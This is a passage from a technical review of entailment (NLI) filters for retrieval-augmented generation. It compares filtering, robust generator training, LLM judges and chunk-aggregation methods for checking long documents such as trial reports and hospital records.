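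The table shows scores out of 100 for a prompt whose worked examples included both top-ranked and low-ranked passages. The scores measure exact matches for Natural Questions and StrategyQA, word overlap (F1) for 2WikiMQA and Bamboogle, and closeness in order of magnitude for Fermi.

| Dataset | No passage | Top result | Top, filtered | Low-ranked | Low-ranked, filtered | Random | Random, filtered |
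|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 29.6 | 32.2 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 62.7 | 55.2 | 38.1 | 47.0 | 26.3 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 66.2 | 62.1 | 65.8 | 52.7 | 65.6 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 23.6 | 28.0 | 13.8 | 27.7 |

Random passages lowered scores by 14 points on average, and the filter removed nearly all of this harm. On StrategyQA and Fermi, even the top result made the answers worse, and the filter removed most or all of that harm too. But where the top result helped, the filter also removed much of the gain. It kept 7.4 of the 11.0 points on Natural Questions, 7.8 of 15.3 on Bamboogle and 7.0 of 21.1 on 2WikiMQA.

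The StrategyQA result is less impressive than it looks, because the filter rejected almost every passage, and a filter that rejected all of them would score the same as a model without retrieval. With the top result, 96.2% of StrategyQA questions had an entailment probability below one third, so the filter can have kept the retrieved version for no more than about 13 questions out of 500. A developer who knew that retrieval hurt on such questions could have turned it off and done almost as well without a classifier.

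Whether the filter helps depends heavily on the search tool. With Google's top result, filtering lowered the average score over the five datasets from 48.3 to 45.0. With ColBERTv2, an open-source search model, filtering raised the average from 39.3 to 42.1. No retrieval averaged 40.5, so retrieval with ColBERTv2 improved on it only when filtered. These averages mix different measures, so they are only a rough guide.

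A model that can answer more questions without retrieval also loses less accuracy when the filter discards its passages. Llama-2-70B scored 38.4 on Natural Questions without retrieval, 41.2 with the top result and 42.0 with the filter added, so the filter did not lower this larger model's score even when the search was good.

Some of the harm came from the prompt. When the worked examples contained no passages, random passages lowered the score by 5.4 points on average instead of 14.0, and the average score with the top result rose from 48.3 to 50.9. Yoran and colleagues suggest that examples with passages lead the model to rely on whatever passages it receives. Changing the examples is much simpler than adding a classifier and seems worth trying first.

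### Useful passages with low scores

The filter lost so much accuracy on 2WikiMQA and Natural Questions because many helpful passages had low entailment scores. The table shows how the questions were distributed when the top search result was used, and how much retrieval changed accuracy in each group.

| Entailment probability | Natural Questions: share | Change from retrieval | 2WikiMQA: share | Change from retrieval |
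|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 32.6% | +11 points | 83.0% | +12 points |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 12.8% | +9 points | 5.6% | +34 points |
| Above 2/3 | 54.6% | +11 points | 11.0% | +55 points |

On Natural Questions, the score did not predict whether a passage would help. On 2WikiMQA it predicted this well, but the lowest-scoring group contained 83% of the cases, so its average gain of 12 points still accounted for more than half of the total benefit (0.83 × 12 ≈ 10 of about 18 points).

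Yoran and colleagues then read 25 cases from each dataset where retrieval had led to the right answer despite a low entailment score. In about half of them, the NLI model was wrong, and the passage did entail what the language model had written. In at least a third of the others, the answer or the intermediate steps were correct but the passage did not directly entail them. The language model had probably combined the passage with knowledge from its training.

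Joren and colleagues give an example of how this happens. A question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The retrieved text describes *Mickey's Safari* as a video game and names Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse in cartoons. Nothing in the text connects the game to the Mickey Mouse series, but a model can easily infer the connection.

A better classifier would recover the passages that BART wrongly rejected. It would still reject the *Mickey's Safari* text, and it should if the purpose is to show the user a source that establishes the answer. But rejecting that text hurts a system judged only on right answers. One entailment threshold can't serve both purposes, and a system could reasonably let the model read a passage but not cite it.

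### Training the generator to ignore bad passages

Yoran and colleagues recommend training the language model to cope with bad passages when a developer can change its weights. They trained a separate copy of Llama-2-13B for each of three datasets, using 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, 500 from 2WikiMQA and 414 from StrategyQA. At each training step, the model received a top, low-ranked or random passage with equal probability and had to produce the correct text whichever it received. A version of GPT-3 wrote the intermediate steps for the multi-step questions. The researchers kept a sequence of steps only if it contained the known intermediate answers or, for StrategyQA, if five attempts all reached the same correct answer. Training took no more than three and a half hours on one graphics processor.

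Training on a dataset improves a model's answers even without passages, so the fair comparison is with a copy trained and tested without retrieval.

| Dataset | Filter, top result | Trained without passages | Trained on mixed passages, top result | Trained on mixed passages, random passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 34.1 | 45.7 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMQA | 39.0 | 42.2 | 66.9 | 41.6 |
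| StrategyQA | 66.2 | 69.8 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Compared with that copy, using the top result added 11.6 points on Natural Questions and 24.7 on 2WikiMQA, while random passages lowered the score by at most 0.6. Training therefore kept the gains that the filter lost. This required bad passages in the training data. A copy trained only on top results did about as well with good passages, but with random ones it scored 37.5 on 2WikiMQA, compared with 41.6 for the copy with mixed training.

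It is less clear how well this carries over to new kinds of question. A copy trained on 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA scored 43.6 on Bamboogle with random passages, below the untrained model's 47.4 with no passages. Training a model to decline is also hard. Joren and colleagues replaced some training answers with "I don't know", but their models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

Training the generator suits a developer who controls the model, knows roughly what users will ask and has a good search tool. Otherwise, a filter is the better choice. A trained generator also does not identify which passage supports its answer, so a system that cites sources still needs a checker. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) uses Yoran and colleagues' trained model as a baseline and compares such training with methods that clean up the passages first.

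### Neutral passages and the search step

A search tool removes most of the plainly irrelevant text before the filter runs. Dai, Liu and Xiong (2024), in *Improve Dense Passage Retrieval with Entailment Tuning*, measured this by giving retrieval models three premises for each hypothesis: one that entailed it, a neutral one that shared its topic or wording, and an unrelated one picked at random. The models easily separated entailing premises from unrelated ones but had difficulty separating them from neutral ones. In practice, a filter will therefore receive mostly neutral passages, so the random passages in Yoran and colleagues' experiments are an easier test than normal use.

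Evidence is mixed on whether random passages or closely related but unhelpful ones mislead models more. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, cite work in which the related passages were worse. Yoran and colleagues found that random passages were worse, perhaps because even the ninth search result sometimes contains a useful fact.

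Dai and colleagues tried to build entailment into the search. There is no answer to test at that stage, so they turn the question into what they call an existence claim. "When did regulators approve velmitrin?" becomes "There exists a known time when regulators approved velmitrin." Any passage that entails the answer also entails this claim, because the answer entails it. But a passage can entail the claim without entailing the answer. For example, "Regulators approved velmitrin after two trials" entails that they approved it at some time but does not give the date.

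One method trains a retriever by joining each passage to its claim with the words "entails that", hiding about 80% of the claim and having the network fill in the missing words. The training data also includes SNLI and MultiNLI pairs in the same format. The network can succeed only if its representation of the passage captures what the passage establishes.

When training started from BERT, the first result contained the answer for 48.5% of Natural Questions, up from 45.2%. The share with an answer somewhere in the first 100 results rose only from 86.1% to 86.4%. The final answers improved by 0.5 to 1.1 points on Natural Questions and 0.1 to 0.4 on TriviaQA. This training does not replace a filter, because more than half of the first results still lacked the answer.

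### Asking a language model to judge the passage

BART-Large is small by current standards, and several newer filters put the question to a general language model. The 115 difficult cases that Joren and colleagues assembled allow a direct comparison with an NLI model. Their precision and recall figures imply these numbers of errors:

| Checker | False acceptances | False rejections | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
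| NLI model, 11 billion weights | 3 | 17 | 82.6% |
| FLAMe, a 24-billion-weight model trained to grade text | 10 | 4 | 87.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | 7 | 8 | 87.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example | 4 | 4 | 93.0% |

Some of the NLI model's 17 rejections may reflect its narrower task of testing one particular answer. It had the fewest false acceptances, so a developer who mainly fears unsupported citations might prefer it to a judge that is more accurate overall. Gemini's errors fell from 15 to 8 when it was given one worked example, which suggests that some came from misunderstanding the task.

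*MAIN-RAG* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) filters passages using only prompts. One copy of a language model answers the question separately from each of up to 20 passages. A second copy is given the passage, question and answer, and judges, yes or no, whether the passage has specific information for the question and the answer is based on that passage. The passage's score is the log probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", so zero means the two are equally likely. A third copy writes the final answer from the passages that pass the filter, ordered from highest score to lowest. For 20 passages, this takes 41 calls to the model.

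The threshold for each question is the average score of its passages. At least one passage always reaches the average, so this filter cannot reject everything, and it has no fallback. For a question about the capital of Gmina Czorsztyn, a Polish district, the average was −8.4, or odds of more than 4,500 to 1 against support. The system still kept some passages and correctly answered "Maniowy". But the surviving text that the paper quotes mentions Maniowy only as a place eight kilometres from a village. Chang and colleagues count this as a success. The answer is accurate, but an evidence filter should have rejected the passage.

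With Llama 3 8B, the filter raised accuracy from 73.1% to 74.1% on TriviaQA and from 61.8% to 64.0% on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and places. The largest gain was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where accuracy was 58.8% without retrieval, 55.6% with unfiltered retrieval and 61.9% with the filter. Some of the improvement probably comes from sorting the passages rather than discarding them. Reversing their order for another model, Mistral 7B, lowered its PopQA score from 58.9% to 53.5%, below the 55.5% it reached with no filter.

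Qin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Memory-Based Optimization for Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, explicitly frame their filter as an NLI problem. The premise is the passage, and the hypothesis is that the passage contains reliable answers that help with the question. Since the hypothesis doesn't include a proposed answer, the filter can run before an answer is generated. The researchers trained smaller models on examples that GPT-4 had labelled.

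The resulting filter kept over 90% of useful passages but removed only a little over 40% of useless ones. If 22% of passages were useful, as in Kim and colleagues' medical searches, filtering would raise that share only to about 30%. Even so, removing this filter lowered the system's accuracy on 2WikiMQA from 56.0% to 52.2% with Qwen2-7B. By contrast, BART's strict filter prevented nearly all the harm on the same dataset but lost two-thirds of the benefit. A lenient filter is probably the better choice when the answering model can ignore some useless passages by itself, but not when the filter determines what the system cites.

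Other designs rely on the answering model itself. *SKILL-RAG* (2025) removes passages that the model judges unhelpful. *Beyond Independent Passages* (2025) warns that relying too much on a model's confidence can lead to mistakes about which documents are noise, and gives less useful passages a lower weight instead of discarding them. *ReFilter* (2026) filters out irrelevant word fragments inside the model rather than whole passages.

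### How much newer models still need a filter

Llama-2-13B was easily misled, but newer models are more robust. Cao and colleagues tested eleven newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,891 questions with 5 to 100 documents from ordinary searches. For every model, the answer with retrieval was at least as good as the one without it more than 75% of the time. This measure is generous because an answer that was already wrong cannot get worse. The models were also much less robust on long answers about a company's products than on short factual ones, which matters for medical systems that write several paragraphs.

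To see how much scores could still improve, the researchers calculated what each model would score if extra documents never made its answer worse. GPT-5 would gain 8 points and the small model Qwen3-4B would gain 15. No real filter could achieve all of this, since the calculation uses the answer key to pick the best answer.

In a gentler version of the fallback, the model first answered from memory and then saw its own draft alongside the retrieved documents. This generally made the answers more consistent, but it lowered the best score of every model outside the Claude family, because the models relied on their drafts and used the documents less.

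## Judging entailment over long documents

Most of the passages in these experiments were no longer than a paragraph or two. A trial report, a guideline or a patient's hospital record can run to many thousands of words, and training on SNLI or MultiNLI does not prepare a classifier for premises that long. The usual remedy is to split the document into chunks, score each chunk against the hypothesis and combine the scores into one verdict, a step called aggregation. This often helps, but both splitting and aggregation add errors.

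### What goes wrong with a long premise

A classifier reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and many classifiers accept at most 512 of them. The software normally drops everything past the limit and still returns three probabilities, without warning the user that part of the document went unread. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses contracts averaging about 2,400 tokens. Such a classifier would read roughly the first fifth of a contract that long. A trial report cut at 512 tokens would often end before the methods. The filter wrongly rejects a document if the supporting sentence was cut, and it may wrongly accept one if the missing text limits the finding to one group of patients.

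Truncation can also happen after splitting if a programmer measures chunks in the wrong unit. Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal (2026) point out in *ChunkRank* that 512 characters can make anywhere from 100 to 400 tokens, depending on the model, so a chunk size chosen for one model may overflow another. The safe course is to count tokens exactly as the checker does. When Nautiyal and colleagues used a general-purpose counter instead of a model's own, it undercounted English text by up to 11.3%.

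Even a document that fits in the model's input may be hard to judge if only one of its dozens of sentences is relevant. Schuster and colleagues trained on five collections whose premises averaged between 17 and 80 tokens. In *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of lengthening the premise while keeping the hypothesis at one sentence. A classifier trained on MultiNLI had a balanced accuracy of 74.3% when it read the source one sentence at a time, and 58.8% when it read the source whole. They capped the whole source at 500 tokens, so truncation probably caused some of the drop.

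Short chunks reduce both problems but create another, because the facts that establish a hypothesis may be in different sentences. Each method below balances giving the classifier too much text against giving it too little in a different way.

### Scoring every pair of sentences

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, wanted to detect summaries that say things their source does not. They found that NLI models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more, so they split both texts into sentences and scored every pair. Let E(i, j) be the probability that document sentence i entails summary sentence j. The method keeps the best score for each summary sentence and then averages over all N of them:

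support(j) = the maximum of E(i, j) over all document sentences i

score = [support(1) + support(2) + … + support(N)] / N

Their example has four document sentences and three summary sentences, the last of which is false.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
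| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The same kind of classifier put the probability of entailment at 0.91 when given the whole document and the whole summary at once. The matrix shows that nothing supports the third sentence, but the average of the three maxima, 0.67, would still pass a threshold of 0.5. The minimum, 0.04, is the better score for an evidence filter in this case, because one invented sentence is enough to mislead a patient.

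The test data were six sets of news summaries that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their articles. Maximum-then-average reached a balanced accuracy of 72.1%. Replacing the average with the minimum lowered this to 68.8%, and replacing the maximum with an average lowered it to 62.8%, presumably because most sentences in an article are unrelated to any one claim. A trained version reached 74.4%. It sorts all of a summary sentence's scores into 50 bins and learns a weight for each bin, which reduces the effect of a single outlying score.

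Schuster and colleagues added a second reading. Their classifier was a version of T5 trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and three further collections, and their procedure for a one-sentence hypothesis is as follows:

1. Score each document sentence for entailment and for contradiction.
2. If none of these scores exceeds 0.5, label the document neutral.
3. Otherwise join the K most entailing sentences and the K most contradicting ones into a new, short premise.
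4. Run the classifier on this premise twice, once with the entailing sentences first and once with the contradicting ones first, and average the results.

If the hypothesis has several sentences, the method scores each one and takes the average or the minimum. On the six summary datasets, the second reading scored 73.5% with the minimum and 73.3% with the average. Laban and colleagues had found the minimum clearly worse, so the choice seems to depend on the classifier and the data. A filter's designer still has reason to prefer the minimum if the classifier rarely rejects a supported sentence.

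The contracts were a harder test, with about 80 sentences each. Schuster and colleagues scored entailment and contradiction separately by F1, which combines precision and recall, and averaged the two scores. Without training on contracts, the classifier scored 0.415 using single sentences and 0.528 after a second reading with K = 5. It scored 0.782 when the researchers supplied the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence and left out the neutral cases. Leaving out the neutral cases makes the task easier, but much of the difficulty evidently lay in finding the right sentences.

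NLI scores were still better than semantic similarity for finding those sentences. For the hypothesis that confidential information includes only technical information, a similarity search returned a clause about using confidential information only for the project, which shares the hypothesis's vocabulary but neither supports nor refutes it. The highest contradiction score went to the clause defining confidential information as information "of whatever form", which refutes the hypothesis. However, the highest entailment score went to the fragment "You the subject-matter expert". Some sentence always scores highest, however meaningless, so only the threshold can keep such a sentence from passing the filter.

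### How finely to split

In *SummaC*, sentence pairs score no higher than whole documents when both are judged by the same classifier. The paper's main comparison gives 72.1% for sentence pairs and 61.3% for whole documents, but it uses a different classifier for each. The one for whole documents was trained on MultiNLI alone, while the one for sentence pairs was also trained on VitaminC, a collection in which small changes to the evidence reverse the verdict on a claim. When Laban and colleagues gave the classifier trained on both the whole document and the whole summary, it also scored 72.1%. It scored 73.1% with the whole document and one summary sentence at a time.

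Glover and colleagues tested this on the same six datasets. The table gives balanced accuracy for three classifiers, with a single summary sentence as the hypothesis in every case. ANLI is a collection of deliberately difficult premise-hypothesis pairs.

| Premise | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on ANLI | Trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single sentence | 74.3% | 72.7% | 75.1% |
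| Several best sentences joined | 69.6% | 73.2% | 76.1% |
| Whole document, up to 500 tokens | 58.8% | 60.6% | 76.4% |

The best premise differed for each classifier, and for the third it also varied by dataset. The whole document did better on four of the six datasets, including one with very condensed summaries (69.8% against 65.6%), and single sentences did better on the other two. Splitting the summary into pieces smaller than a sentence lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 71.4%, so atomic claims do not always make better hypotheses.

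These results are a limited guide to medicine. All the documents were news articles, which tend to put the main facts first, so a 500-token cap would remove fewer important facts than it would from a trial report. The *SummaC* figures may also be too high. Glover and colleagues learned from its authors that they had chosen the thresholds for the maximum-then-average method on the test data. The published code also subtracts each pair's contradiction score from its entailment score, although the paper describes using entailment alone. With thresholds chosen properly, the subtraction lowered the result for single sentences from 75.1% to 69.0%.

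Lattimer, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*, went in the other direction with a method called SCALE, which uses chunks of about 512 tokens. The language model Flan-T5 reads a chunk and a sentence and answers whether the first implies the second. The method compares only the scores of "Yes" and "No":

P(chunk, sentence) = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

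SCALE(sentence) = the maximum of P(chunk, sentence) over all chunks

The test of SCALE used 52 television scripts, averaging 6,073 tokens, and people judged sentences from summaries of them. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance, in percent, that a supported sentence scores higher than an unsupported one. SCALE with the large version of Flan-T5 scored 76.1. The trained version of *SummaC* scored 50.9, barely above chance, and the method of Schuster and colleagues scored 42.2, worse than chance. A single line of dialogue often means little without the lines around it, so it is not surprising that sentence-level methods did badly.

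The three methods use different language models, so chunk size may not explain the whole gap. But with the model unchanged, SCALE's accuracy rose steeply as its chunks grew to about 1,000 tokens. SCALE's advantage on TRUE, a benchmark of eleven datasets, is weaker evidence for chunking. Most texts in TRUE are under 512 tokens and would fit into one chunk, so the comparison is mainly between language models.

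Large chunks are less useful to a reader who wants to check a citation. To find the supporting line, SCALE divides the document in two, keeps the half with the higher score, and repeats this until one line remains. In 47% of cases, SCALE with its larger model found a line that annotators had marked as relevant, compared with 34% for Schuster and colleagues' method. It also took about a third as long. If the search picks the wrong half at the start, it can't find the supporting line later.

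### Subtracting the strongest contradiction

A more recent method avoids choosing a single chunk size. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, divide the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping chunks. A small language model breaks the response into atomic claims, and a version of DeBERTa scores each claim against every chunk:

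score(claim) = (highest entailment probability in any chunk) − (highest contradiction probability in any chunk)

The two probabilities may come from different chunks. If any claim scores zero or less, the method rejects the whole response. Otherwise, it accepts the response if the geometric mean of the claim scores is above 0.5.

Their worked example uses a news report about a transit plan and made-up probabilities. The claim is that Mayor Ortiz opposed the plan. The strongest support, at 0.18, comes from a sentence about a council member who voted against it. The strongest contradiction, at 0.86, comes from the sentence in which the mayor praises the expansion. The claim scores −0.68, and the reviewer can see which sentence contradicted it.

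Oukelmoun and colleagues tested the method on news summaries, dialogue summaries, deliberately altered summaries and answers to biomedical research questions. They ran each test with three different language models extracting the claims, so the results below are given as ranges. F1, precision and recall measure how well the method detects unfaithful responses, so precision is the share of rejected responses that were unfaithful.

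| Test set | F1, whole text at once | F1, claims and chunks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (QAGS-CNN/DM) | 0.638 | 0.734–0.771 | 58–64% | 96–100% |
| Dialogue (TofuEval) | 0.286 | 0.333–0.362 | 21–22% | 82–95% |
| Altered summaries (FalseSum) | 0.465 | 0.678–0.731 | 53–62% | 86–95% |
| Biomedical (PubMedQA) | 0.429 | 0.455–0.672 | 31–51% | 89–98% |

The method catches nearly everything it should reject, but it also rejects much that it should keep. On dialogue, almost four out of five rejections were false. On the biomedical questions, measuring the distance in meaning between the response and the source, without testing entailment, gave an F1 of 0.603. This was better than the full method when it used one of the three claim extractors. The experiments also changed the chunks and the claims at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much the chunks contributed.

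The formula probably causes much of the over-rejection. Suppose a full report on velmitrin, the invented drug from earlier, states that HbA1c did not change in the 40 participants with kidney disease. If that sentence is alone in a chunk, it could get a contradiction probability of 0.5 for the claim that velmitrin lowered HbA1c in adults with type 2 diabetes. Even if another chunk entails the claim at 0.9, the score is only 0.4 and the filter rejects a supported answer. Each added chunk increases the chance of this error.

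The five chunk sizes also grow with the document, because the program never makes more than 31 chunks in total. In an 80-sentence contract, the smallest chunks would contain five sentences each. The program also leaves truncation on. If the limit were 512 tokens, only the 16 smallest chunks of a 6,000-token document would fit without being cut.

### Support split between methods and results

Papers on clinical trials rarely state a whole finding in one sentence. The methods section describes who took part, and the results section, often pages later, describes what happened to "the velmitrin group". Suppose the filter tests the claim about adults with type 2 diabetes against each sentence separately and gets these illustrative scores:

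- Methods: "We assigned 400 adults with type 2 diabetes to velmitrin or placebo." Entailment: 0.04.
- Results: "HbA1c fell by 0.9 percentage points in the velmitrin group." Entailment: 0.35.
- Both sentences together. Entailment: 0.92.

The highest score for any single sentence is 0.35, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects a paper that fully supports the answer. The classifier judged both sentences correctly. The error comes entirely from aggregating by maximum, which keeps only the best chunk's score and can't combine evidence split across two sentences.

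Larger chunks help only if they include both sections, which chunks of 512 tokens generally would not. Of the 31 chunks in *Decomposed Entailment*, only the longest would contain both sentences, and those are the most likely to have their ends truncated. A second reading of the selected sentences could succeed, but only if the methods sentence is among them. With a score of 0.04, it would probably be passed over for a sentence in the discussion that mentions HbA1c. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly handle evidence spread across several sentences. They saw little harm from this in their data, where most sentences could be understood alone.

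Decontextualization, described earlier, fixes the problem at its source by rewriting the results sentence to name the participants. Another option is to split the hypothesis into "velmitrin lowered HbA1c" and "the participants were adults with type 2 diabetes", so that each half has a sentence that entails it. But if a paper reports one trial in adults and another in children, and the drug worked only in the adults, the claims "velmitrin lowered HbA1c" and "the participants were children" would both pass, and the filter would accept the false claim that velmitrin lowered HbA1c in children.

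Testing every pair of sentences together would avoid that mistake in principle, though a document of 80 sentences has 3,160 pairs. The extra computation might be tolerable, but each pair is another chance for the classifier to be wrong.

### False acceptances multiply with the number of chunks

Under the maximum rule, a document passes if any one of its chunks does. Let *p* be the chance that the classifier wrongly accepts a single chunk and *n* the number of chunks. If the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly accepting the whole document is

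1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A classifier that wrongly accepts only *p* = 2% of single chunks seems very accurate, but over 31 chunks it would wrongly accept 1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47% of the documents that do not support the answer.

| Chunks | Documents wrongly accepted at 2% per chunk | Rate per chunk needed to keep this to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 12 | 22% | 0.43% |
| 31 | 47% | 0.17% |
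| 80 | 80% | 0.06% |

One of the television scripts contains about twelve 512-token chunks. False acceptances do more harm when few documents support the answer. Suppose that 10% of documents support it, and that the filter accepts 82.5% of those, the rate used earlier, and 47% of the rest. Then only about one in six accepted documents supports the answer.

The 47% figure assumes that errors on different chunks are independent, but the chunks overlap. In the five-size scheme, each sentence appears in five chunks, one of each size. A misleading sentence that causes an error in one of them will often cause errors in others, so errors cluster in the same document. If the classifier were always wrong about either all 31 chunks or none, the rate would stay at 2%. If it were wrong about a larger chunk only when it was also wrong about one of the 16 smallest, the rate would be 1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%.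 Short documents can also produce duplicate chunks. The eight-sentence transit report gives 23 chunks, but only 15 are distinct, because dividing it into 8 parts and into 16 parts yields the same eight single sentences.

Chunks that share no text are not independent either, because they are all judged against the same hypothesis. If one hypothesis in ten is worded so vaguely that the classifier wrongly accepts 20% of chunks for it, and the classifier never errs on the other nine, the average error rate is still 2% per chunk. Over 31 chunks, the filter then wrongly accepts almost every document paired with a vague hypothesis and no others, which is about 10% of documents. The real figure for a given filter could be nearly anything between 2% and 47%, and the only way to find it is to run the complete filter on whole documents that people have labelled, rather than on single chunks.

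One remedy is to score fewer chunks and set a higher threshold for entailment. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a checker that splits documents into chunks of 15 sentences and uses a search model to pick the best five. It accepts an NLI verdict of entailment only if the score is above 0.99 and passes every other case to a large language model. Scoring fewer chunks leaves fewer chances for error, but those chances still grow with the number of documents because the checker counts a claim as supported if at least one document supports it.

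### Checking facts against hospital records

Entailment is hard to judge over hospital records because they consist of many notes written by different people over days or weeks. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) studied 200 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. When a patient leaves, a physician writes a discharge summary, which recounts the stay and sets out what should happen next. The researchers used the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B to split each summary into atomic facts and check each fact against the earlier notes. A fact counted as supported if any one chunk of the notes supported every meaningful detail in it.

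Of 33,522 facts in the physicians' summaries, only 18.8% had support in the notes. For summaries written by two language models from the same notes, the shares were 65.4% and 63.5%. The gap does not show that the models were more accurate, because physicians add decisions made at discharge, such as new medications and follow-up visits, and unrecorded details from talking to the patient. The notes given to the checker also excluded laboratory tables and medication orders. A filter that required support from these notes would therefore discard about four-fifths of what physicians wrote, much of it presumably true.

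The any-chunk rule hardly applied here, so it had little chance to distort these numbers in either of the ways just described. A chunk could contain 96,000 characters, and the researchers had limited the notes to about 5,650 tokens, very roughly 23,000 characters, to suit the models writing the summaries. The checker must therefore have processed all the available notes as one chunk in nearly every case.

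Truncation does not explain the low support, because the supported share was even lower, at 14.3%, in the 114 admissions with complete notes. The notes were too long in the other 86 of the 200 admissions, so the researchers kept the earliest notes and dropped the later ones, which are the most likely to mention discharge plans. The longest record had 133,640 tokens, of which about 4% remained.

Errors by the checker matter more. Five clinicians reviewed 20 of its support decisions and agreed with 19. In a larger audit, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 89.9% of the "supported" labels and 86.0% of the "not supported" ones. The checker labelled 81.2% of the physicians' facts "not supported", so errors in that group have a large effect on the total. If the audit was right and its rates hold for the physicians' facts, about 28% of them have support (0.188 × 0.899 + 0.812 × 0.140), compared with the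 published 18.8%. This is only a rough correction, because the audit mixed facts from physicians and models.

A system that searched complete records would face the full aggregation problem. If it treated each note as a chunk, the median admission in this study would have 13 chunks. A statement such as "kidney function worsened during the stay" might require values from both the first and fifth days' notes, so no single note would entail it.

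### Models that can read the whole document

Many current language models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, enough for almost any paper and most hospital records. Early evidence suggested that reading everything at once works better. On the television scripts, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 77.95, while the best version of SCALE that Lattimer and colleagues compared with it reached 73.86, even with the threshold that suited SCALE best. ChatGPT, which could then read only 4,096 tokens and so received shortened scripts, scored 56.5. GPT-4 was also much more expensive, at $102 for 52 scripts, but prices for that level of ability have since fallen sharply.

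More recent evidence comes mainly from question answering. Nautiyal and colleagues compared reading the whole text in one pass with asking the question of each chunk separately. The two methods did equally well on questions that a single passage can answer, but such questions do not test cases like the methods and results sentences, where the support is split. Nautiyal and colleagues also found that no method of ranking the chunks' answers reliably beat taking the answer from the first chunk that gave one, because a good reader usually returns nothing for a chunk without the answer. Similarly, if an entailment classifier reliably recognized neutral chunks, the choice of aggregation rule would matter much less.

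Other results favour selecting passages even when inputs are very long. In *Dynamic Chunking and Selection for Reading Comprehension of Ultra-Long Context*, Sheng, Yao and colleagues (2025) split texts where the meaning shifts between neighbouring sentences and trained a classifier to pick the chunks relevant to the question. Their method beat strong alternatives and remained robust on texts up to 256,000 tokens long.

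In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested six checkers on science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers. They rewrote summaries in ways that should not change the verdict, such as paraphrasing them or turning a statement into an equivalent negative one, and checked whether the scores changed. All six were sensitive to some rewrites. The most stable was a version of MiniCheck with a 32,000-token window, though it had trouble with the negative statements, especially in legal text. Giving the checkers more of the text around each retrieved sentence made most of them more stable, but the benefit depended on the subject. All of them became less reliable on dense claims that resemble many parts of the source. The study measured whether scores stayed consistent, not whether they were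 correct, so a checker that was consistently wrong would have done well. Most of these checkers are smaller and older than the best current language models.

Documents may need to be truncated even when a model has a long context window. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, chosen because it handled long inputs well, to check claims against collections of news articles, but still had to cut anything beyond 40,960 tokens. None of these studies uses a leading 2026 model to compare splitting with a single reading for entailment over full medical records. For a document that fits comfortably in the context window, a single reading by a strong model is probably the better default, since it avoids both failures of the maximum rule.

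The reader still needs to know where the support is. Dua and colleagues required their checker to copy an exact quotation from the notes for every fact it accepted. A program can search the notes for those words, so an invented quotation is easy to catch. But one continuous quotation can't cover a fact whose evidence lies in two distant notes, so a checker that follows the instruction strictly will either reject the fact or quote only part of its support.

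## Agreement between entailment labels and human readers

Every accuracy figure for an entailment filter depends on labels that people assigned, usually by a majority vote of three to five raters. In SNLI and MultiNLI, all five people who judged a pair agreed only about 58% of the time. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) shows that many disagreements persist however many people rate the pair, so carelessness, which more raters would average out, does not explain them all.

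### Why more raters do not settle some pairs

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski drew 100 pairs from each of five NLI collections and had 50 people rate each pair. Raters moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". After the researchers removed unreliable raters and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair would scatter around a single value, but they would form two clusters if people read the pair in two different ways. The researchers held back ten ratings per pair, fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of curves to the rest, and checked which better predicted the ten. Most pairs had one consensus, but for 20% of pairs the mixture put more than a fifth of its weight on a second cluster. Extra clusters generally improved the predictions, so they were not due to chance in the sample.

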